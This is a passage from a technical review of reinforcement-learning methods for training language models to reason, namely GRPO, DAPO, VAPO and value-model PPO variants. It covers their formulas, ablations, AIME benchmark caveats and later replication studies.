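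DeepSeek has moved closer to DAPO on the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* generally keeps the penalty but reports that a weak one, or none, can work better for mathematics. Yue, Chen and colleagues found that a penalty with a weight of 0.001 left GRPO's average accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts.

DeepSeek also deals with the mismatch between generation and training programs. It leaves out responses with negative advantages if the current policy has moved too far from the probabilities recorded when the model wrote them. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes and can be misled by ones it would no longer make.

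DeepSeek still used GRPO for only part of the training of the V4 models it previewed in 2026. It trained separate specialist models with supervised examples and GRPO, then taught a single model to imitate them on responses that the single model wrote itself. There were more than ten specialists, according to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train*, a technical blog post from April 2026.

### Did training create new ways of reasoning?

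*DAPO* says that reflection and backtracking, such as checking earlier steps, were absent at first and emerged during training. Alternatively, the base model may already have been able to reason in these ways, and training may have made it do so more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether training only makes a model more reliable. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If so, training should raise pass@1 but not pass@k for large k. They compared the released DAPO model with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on AIME 2024. The DAPO model scored nearly 30% higher with one attempt per problem, but the base model caught up and then overtook it as the number of attempts grew. GRPO-trained models showed the same pattern on several benchmarks.

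Lucky guesses could explain part of this result. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The team therefore removed easily guessed problems and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. That check used 7B models, so it is unclear how much guessing helped the 32B base model against DAPO. The comparison with DAPO also capped responses at 16,384 tokens, while DAPO had trained its model with a limit of 20,480, so the model may have missed some hard problems it could have solved with more tokens.

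Direct examples are stronger evidence that base models can reflect. In one response to an AIME 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-7B calculated a negative number of residents, wrote that this was impossible and tried again. After another failed attempt, it reached the correct answer, 73. Yue, Chen and colleagues picked this response by hand from 2,048 samples, so it shows that the behaviour was possible but doesn't show that it was common. They also cite three earlier studies that traced such reflection to the base model.

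So the evidence suggests that DAPO mostly made existing abilities more reliable. That is still valuable, since people rarely have a way to pick the one right answer out of hundreds. This finding may not hold for all reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues point to ProRL, a study in which training a 1.5B model for much longer produced solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

### How much AIME 2024 scores can show

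Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO three times under the same settings and got AIME 2024 scores of 37.2, 35.1 and 35.2. The standard deviation was 1.2 points, so two runs of the same method would typically differ by a point or two. If a 32B model varies as much, chance could explain the DAPO paper's 1-point gain from token-level loss and 2-point gain from Clip-Higher, but not the 20-point gap between ByteDance's plain GRPO and full DAPO.

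Prior exposure to the problems is harder to rule out. The same DAPO-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 35.8 on AIME 2024 but only 15.9 on AIME 2025, a drop equivalent to six problems. The 2025 contest was held after Alibaba had released the base model, so the model may have done better in 2024 because it had seen some of the problems before, but the 2025 contest may also have been harder for it. Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer model that Yang and colleagues allowed to write much longer responses, dropped less, from 37.3 to 27.4.

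Gaps between methods can also be smaller on the newer AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Near-boundary Stochastic Rescue improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 4.9 points on AIME 2024 but by 1.7 on AIME 2025, and it improved Qwen3-8B-Base by 6.4 and 4.3 points. A real improvement on AIME 2024 can therefore overstate how much better a model will do on new problems.

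## VAPO: bringing the value model back

GRPO and DAPO give every token in a response the same advantage, so they don't credit useful steps more than mistaken ones. VAPO is ByteDance Seed's attempt to fix this by returning to PPO and its value model.

*VAPO* argues that crediting individual steps matters especially in long solutions, because one small error can ruin them. It also argues that a value model's predictions should be less noisy than a single final reward, and that what the model learns from one response can carry over to others. But in the paper's test, plain PPO scored only 5 points on AIME 2024.

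### Generalized advantage estimation

Generalized advantage estimation starts from the changes in the value model's predictions. Let V_t be the prediction just before the policy writes token t, and R the final reward. The token changes the prediction by

δ_t = V_(t+1) − V_t, or R − V_t for the last token

The advantage adds up this change and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + λ × δ_(t+1) + λ² × δ_(t+2) + …

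The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a response fails, so that R = −1, and consists of three steps, each treated as one token:

| Step | Prediction before the step | Change (δ) | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful idea | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Algebra slip | +0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| Final answer | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

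With λ = 0, the useful idea gets credit even though the response failed. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out and the advantage is R − V_t, so the idea is also penalized for the later slip. A low λ relies on the value model, whose errors bias the training, while a high λ relies on the actual reward, which is noisier because it depends on everything the policy wrote afterwards.

### Why PPO failed on long responses

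Two of VAPO's main authors had already investigated PPO's failure in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025). The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of the required format, then trained it with plain PPO. Responses soon became much shorter, accuracy fell, and the model ended at 5.6 on AIME. The team traced this to two practices carried over from training chatbots.

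One practice was to initialize the value model from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, and it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a value model, its predictions therefore rise as the response gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good. Most changes in the prediction are then positive, and their sum inflates the advantages of early tokens. The policy learns to favour early tokens over later ones, and its responses get shorter.

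The other habit was to set λ to 0.95, a common choice for simulated robots and video games. At that setting, the final reward's weight falls to 0.95^100, or about 0.006, for a token 100 places before the end. PPO normally uses the same λ to compute the value model's training targets, so over most of a long response the value model was learning from its own later predictions instead of from the reward.

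Yuan and colleagues fixed both problems with a method called VC-PPO (Value-Calibrated PPO). In value pretraining, they hold the policy fixed, let it generate responses, and train the value model on the actual rewards until its predictions are accurate. They then train the value model with λ = 1, so the full reward reaches every token, but keep a lower λ for the policy to reduce noise.

With responses capped at about 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9 and GRPO scored 35.8. With a cap of about 16,000, the scores were 48.8 and 38.9. Setting λ to 1 for the policy as well as the value model lowered VC-PPO's score at the 8,000-token cap to 29.4, while policy values of 0.95 and 0.99 gave nearly equal scores. This is good evidence that the value model's predictions within a response helped. However, the comparison was with plain GRPO, not DAPO.

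### What VAPO adds

VAPO keeps both fixes and makes the policy's λ depend on the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(α × l), with α = 0.05

This gives a λ of 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights in the advantage formula add up to roughly 1/(1 − λ), which measures the advantage's reach, or how many tokens ahead it takes into account. In VAPO the reach is always 5% of the response length, or 5, 50 and 500 tokens in these examples. A fixed λ of 0.95 has a reach of about 20 tokens, so VAPO's reach is longer for responses of more than 400 tokens and shorter for responses below that length.

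The team's argument for this change is only partly convincing. The *VAPO* paper objects to a fixed λ because the reward's weight becomes effectively zero in long responses. But with α = 0.05, the weight at the first token of a long response is still about e^(−20), or two billionths, and it stays below 0.00005 throughout the first half. The reward still affects the updates for early tokens almost entirely through the value model. The formula bases those updates on a longer stretch of the value model's predictions, which helps only if the predictions are good.

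VAPO also takes Clip-Higher and the token-level loss from DAPO, and it averages the loss over all tokens in the training batch, as the public verl code does. It samples 16 responses per question, whereas the plain PPO run used 16 times as many questions with one response each. A value model can work with one response per question, but the team found that contrasting right and wrong answers to the same question helped slightly.

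The last addition is an imitation loss, with a weight of 0.1, that raises the probability of every token in correct responses, regardless of its advantage. Because the loss averages only over those tokens, its effect on each of them is largest when correct responses are rare. In the first update, it is equivalent to adding 0.4 to each of these tokens' advantages if they make up a quarter of the batch's tokens, and 10 if they make up only 1%. This helps the model learn more from rare successes, but it also reinforces any mistaken steps in them, which works against the step-by-step credit the value model is meant to provide.

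### The score of 60 and what produced it

VAPO reached 60.4 on AIME 2024 within 5,000 steps, and three runs peaked at 60 to 61. It passed DAPO's 50 points in 60% of DAPO's steps. The team then removed one part at a time:

| Part removed | AIME 2024 score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Separate λ for value model and policy | 33 | 27 |
| Length-adaptive λ | 45 | 15 |
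| Clip-Higher | 46 | 14 |
| Token-level loss | 53 | 7 |
| Imitation loss | 54 | 6 |
| 16 responses per question | 55 | 5 |
| None (full VAPO) | 60 | – |

The losses add up to 123 points, but VAPO scored only 55 points higher than plain PPO, so the techniques depend on one another. Without value pretraining, training collapses as it does with plain PPO, so the other six changes achieve little. Removing Clip-Higher lowers the score by 14 points here, but adding it raised the score by only 2 in DAPO's ablation, which tested it alongside different techniques.

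The table also lacks a run of VAPO with a group average in place of the value model, which would best test the team's argument. DAPO is not quite a substitute for that run because it has no imitation loss, and removing that loss from VAPO shrinks its lead over DAPO from 10 points to 4. DAPO also has dynamic sampling and a length penalty, neither of which the VAPO paper lists among its method's components. The value model may well account for much of the lead, but the experiments do not show how much.

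The *VAPO* abstract describes its comparison with DAPO and DeepSeek's 32B run as using identical experimental settings. All three started from the same base model, and VAPO and DAPO used the same batch size and measured accuracy the same way. But the paper does not specify VAPO's training questions or maximum response length. VAPO's value model also started from a reward model, which DAPO did not need, and the paper does not identify the data used to train it.

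The steps also differ in how much computation they take. Each VAPO step updates two networks, and value pretraining adds 50 steps before the policy starts to learn. In a later system with a value model, described below, each step took 27% to 40% longer than with a version of GRPO. If VAPO's overhead was similar, running 60% as many steps as DAPO would take 76% to 84% as long. DAPO has overhead too, because it generates responses that dynamic sampling discards. VAPO was probably still faster, but by less than the step counts suggest.

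VAPO is also much harder to check than DAPO. Its paper announces no code or weights. In 2026 verl listed DAPO among its supported algorithms and linked to code for reproducing it, but for VAPO it linked only to the paper. No team outside ByteDance is known to have reproduced the score of 60.4. Later studies, described below, test parts of the method on other models.

### Both methods in Seed1.5-Thinking

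ByteDance combined the two methods in a much larger model in April 2025. The model, described in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), has 200 billion parameters, with 20 billion of them active for each token. Its training used value pretraining, separate and length-adaptive λ, and the imitation loss from the VAPO line of work, together with DAPO's dynamic sampling, Clip-Higher and token-level loss. The model scored 86.7 on AIME 2024 and 77.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

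The result shows that the techniques work together at scale, but it cannot show how much they contributed, because the model first learned from 400,000 worked examples and the report gives no comparison with another algorithm. According to the report, two runs could differ by as much as 10 points, which explains why ByteDance cared so much about stability and why three nearly equal scores are an important part of the case for VAPO.

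ByteDance also replaced DAPO's simple text comparison of answers with a language model that judged whether two answers were equivalent, such as 2^19 and 524,288. On 456 difficult cases labelled by people, a judge that reasoned before deciding was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 82.7% for one that did not. According to *Seed1.5-Thinking*, reasoning also made the judge harder to exploit. For creative writing and other tasks without a definite answer, the team used a reward model trained on human preferences. The team thus extended the algorithms beyond mathematics, but with less certain rewards than in the original experiments.

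### How accurate is the value model?

In May 2025, in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues asked whether any network could predict rewards accurately across so many possible lines of reasoning, and whether the formula for λ was more than a tuned rule of thumb. The paper is weak evidence against VAPO because it has no experiments and misdescribes some methods, including DAPO. But later experiments are relevant to both questions.

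Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, measured the accuracy of value models directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on DAPO's questions and chose 19 points within each of 64 responses. From each point, they had the policy finish the response at least 128 times and counted how often it succeeded. The success rate often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the value model's predictions stayed nearly flat, a problem the team calls value flattening.

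Part of the explanation lies in training the value model with λ = 1, as VC-PPO and VAPO do. Every token in a response then has the same target, the final reward R. The average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (V_t − R)² = (average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions

The second part penalises any change in the predictions within a response. The best predictions would still be the true success rates if data were unlimited, because different responses pass through similar points and end differently, but with limited data the network can easily reduce the error by making its predictions flat. Neighbouring tokens make this worse, because their contexts are almost identical and they produce almost the same updates to the network.

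Li and colleagues therefore trained the value model only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus one near the end of long responses. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 45.6 with this method, compared with 37.6 with ordinary PPO and 39.3 with GRPO. The gain was smaller on an 8B model, which scored 50.5, compared with 48.5 with PPO and 47.9 with GRPO.

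Unlike VAPO, their PPO baseline used λ = 1 for the policy as well as the value model, and it warmed up the value model for only 20 batches. However, flat predictions could do more harm in VAPO. With α = 0.05, an early token's advantage consists almost entirely of changes in the prediction over the next few percent of the response. If the prediction barely changes there, the token's advantage is close to zero, whether the final answer is right or wrong. VAPO's high score suggests that its value model's predictions were not completely flat, but the team did not publish a test of this kind.

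In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in value pretraining. VC-PPO pretrains the value model on responses from the starting policy, whose long responses are rarely correct. For their 35B model, 5% of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% late in training. A value model that has seen only the early responses could learn that long responses usually fail. The team instead pretrained on responses from policies of different strengths, which gave better predictions early in training and a higher final score. This run also used a different amount of pretraining data, so the mix of policies may not explain the whole gain.

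### How far to rely on it, and when it pays

The best value of α determines how much the policy should rely on these imperfect predictions. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested it in a study of more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used VAPO's formula with α at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. At the first token of a long response, the final reward then has a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51, respectively. They also varied the batch size, the number of responses behind each update. For a 3B model with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks included:

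| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

PPO leads when batches are small, and GRPO catches up as they grow. Wei and colleagues explain this with an approximation for how closely an update points in the ideal direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

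c ÷ √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the batch size, ν measures noise, and c is the best alignment the method could reach with unlimited data. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With a batch of 100 responses, PPO's alignment is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.45. With 1,000, PPO's is 0.76 and GRPO's is 0.85. Larger batches average out GRPO's noise but cannot remove the bias from a faulty value model. The team confirmed the approximation by measuring gradients in simulated control tasks, but not in its language-model runs.

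VAPO's α of 0.05 makes it rely on the value model even more than the lowest setting in this study, the one that fell behind GRPO. VAPO used 512 responses per update, and the 3B results suggest that so low an α gives little or no advantage at that size. VAPO's lead over DAPO might come from its other parts, or from training a larger model on longer responses. Value models did have an advantage on longer tasks in the study. When a 4B model worked through multi-step command-line tasks, PPO led GRPO by 5 to 6 points with 512 responses per update, and the methods drew level only at 2,048. Those runs used a single training seed and did not include α = 0.1.

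Shen and colleagues set α to 1.5, thirty times VAPO's setting, and compared their system with a modern version of GRPO. On a 35B model, the average over seven benchmarks was 80.5 with the value model and 76.4 without it. On a 397B model, the average over five benchmarks was 87.3 with it and 85.1 without. The 35B system also used its value model to pick questions of suitable difficulty before generating responses, but it kept most of its lead without that feature, scoring 79.0. These are the largest tests of VAPO's formula outside ByteDance. They support keeping a value model even with 512 or more responses per update, at least when responses can run to 50,000 tokens. The team did not systematically repeat its runs with different random seeds.

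The value model also helps when the policy generates only one response per question, which leaves GRPO with no other responses to compare it with. In that setting, the 35B system reached 80.9, while the better of two methods without a value model peaked at 70.4 and then declined. Generating one response per question is useful because training does not have to wait for the slowest response in each group.

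Whether the extra network saves computing time depends on the computing budget. In the command-line tasks, Wei and colleagues found that PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours versus 342). At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing. These estimates exclude pretraining the value model, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the command-line tasks and was shared across the PPO runs. For a single small run, pretraining would use up a good part of the saving.
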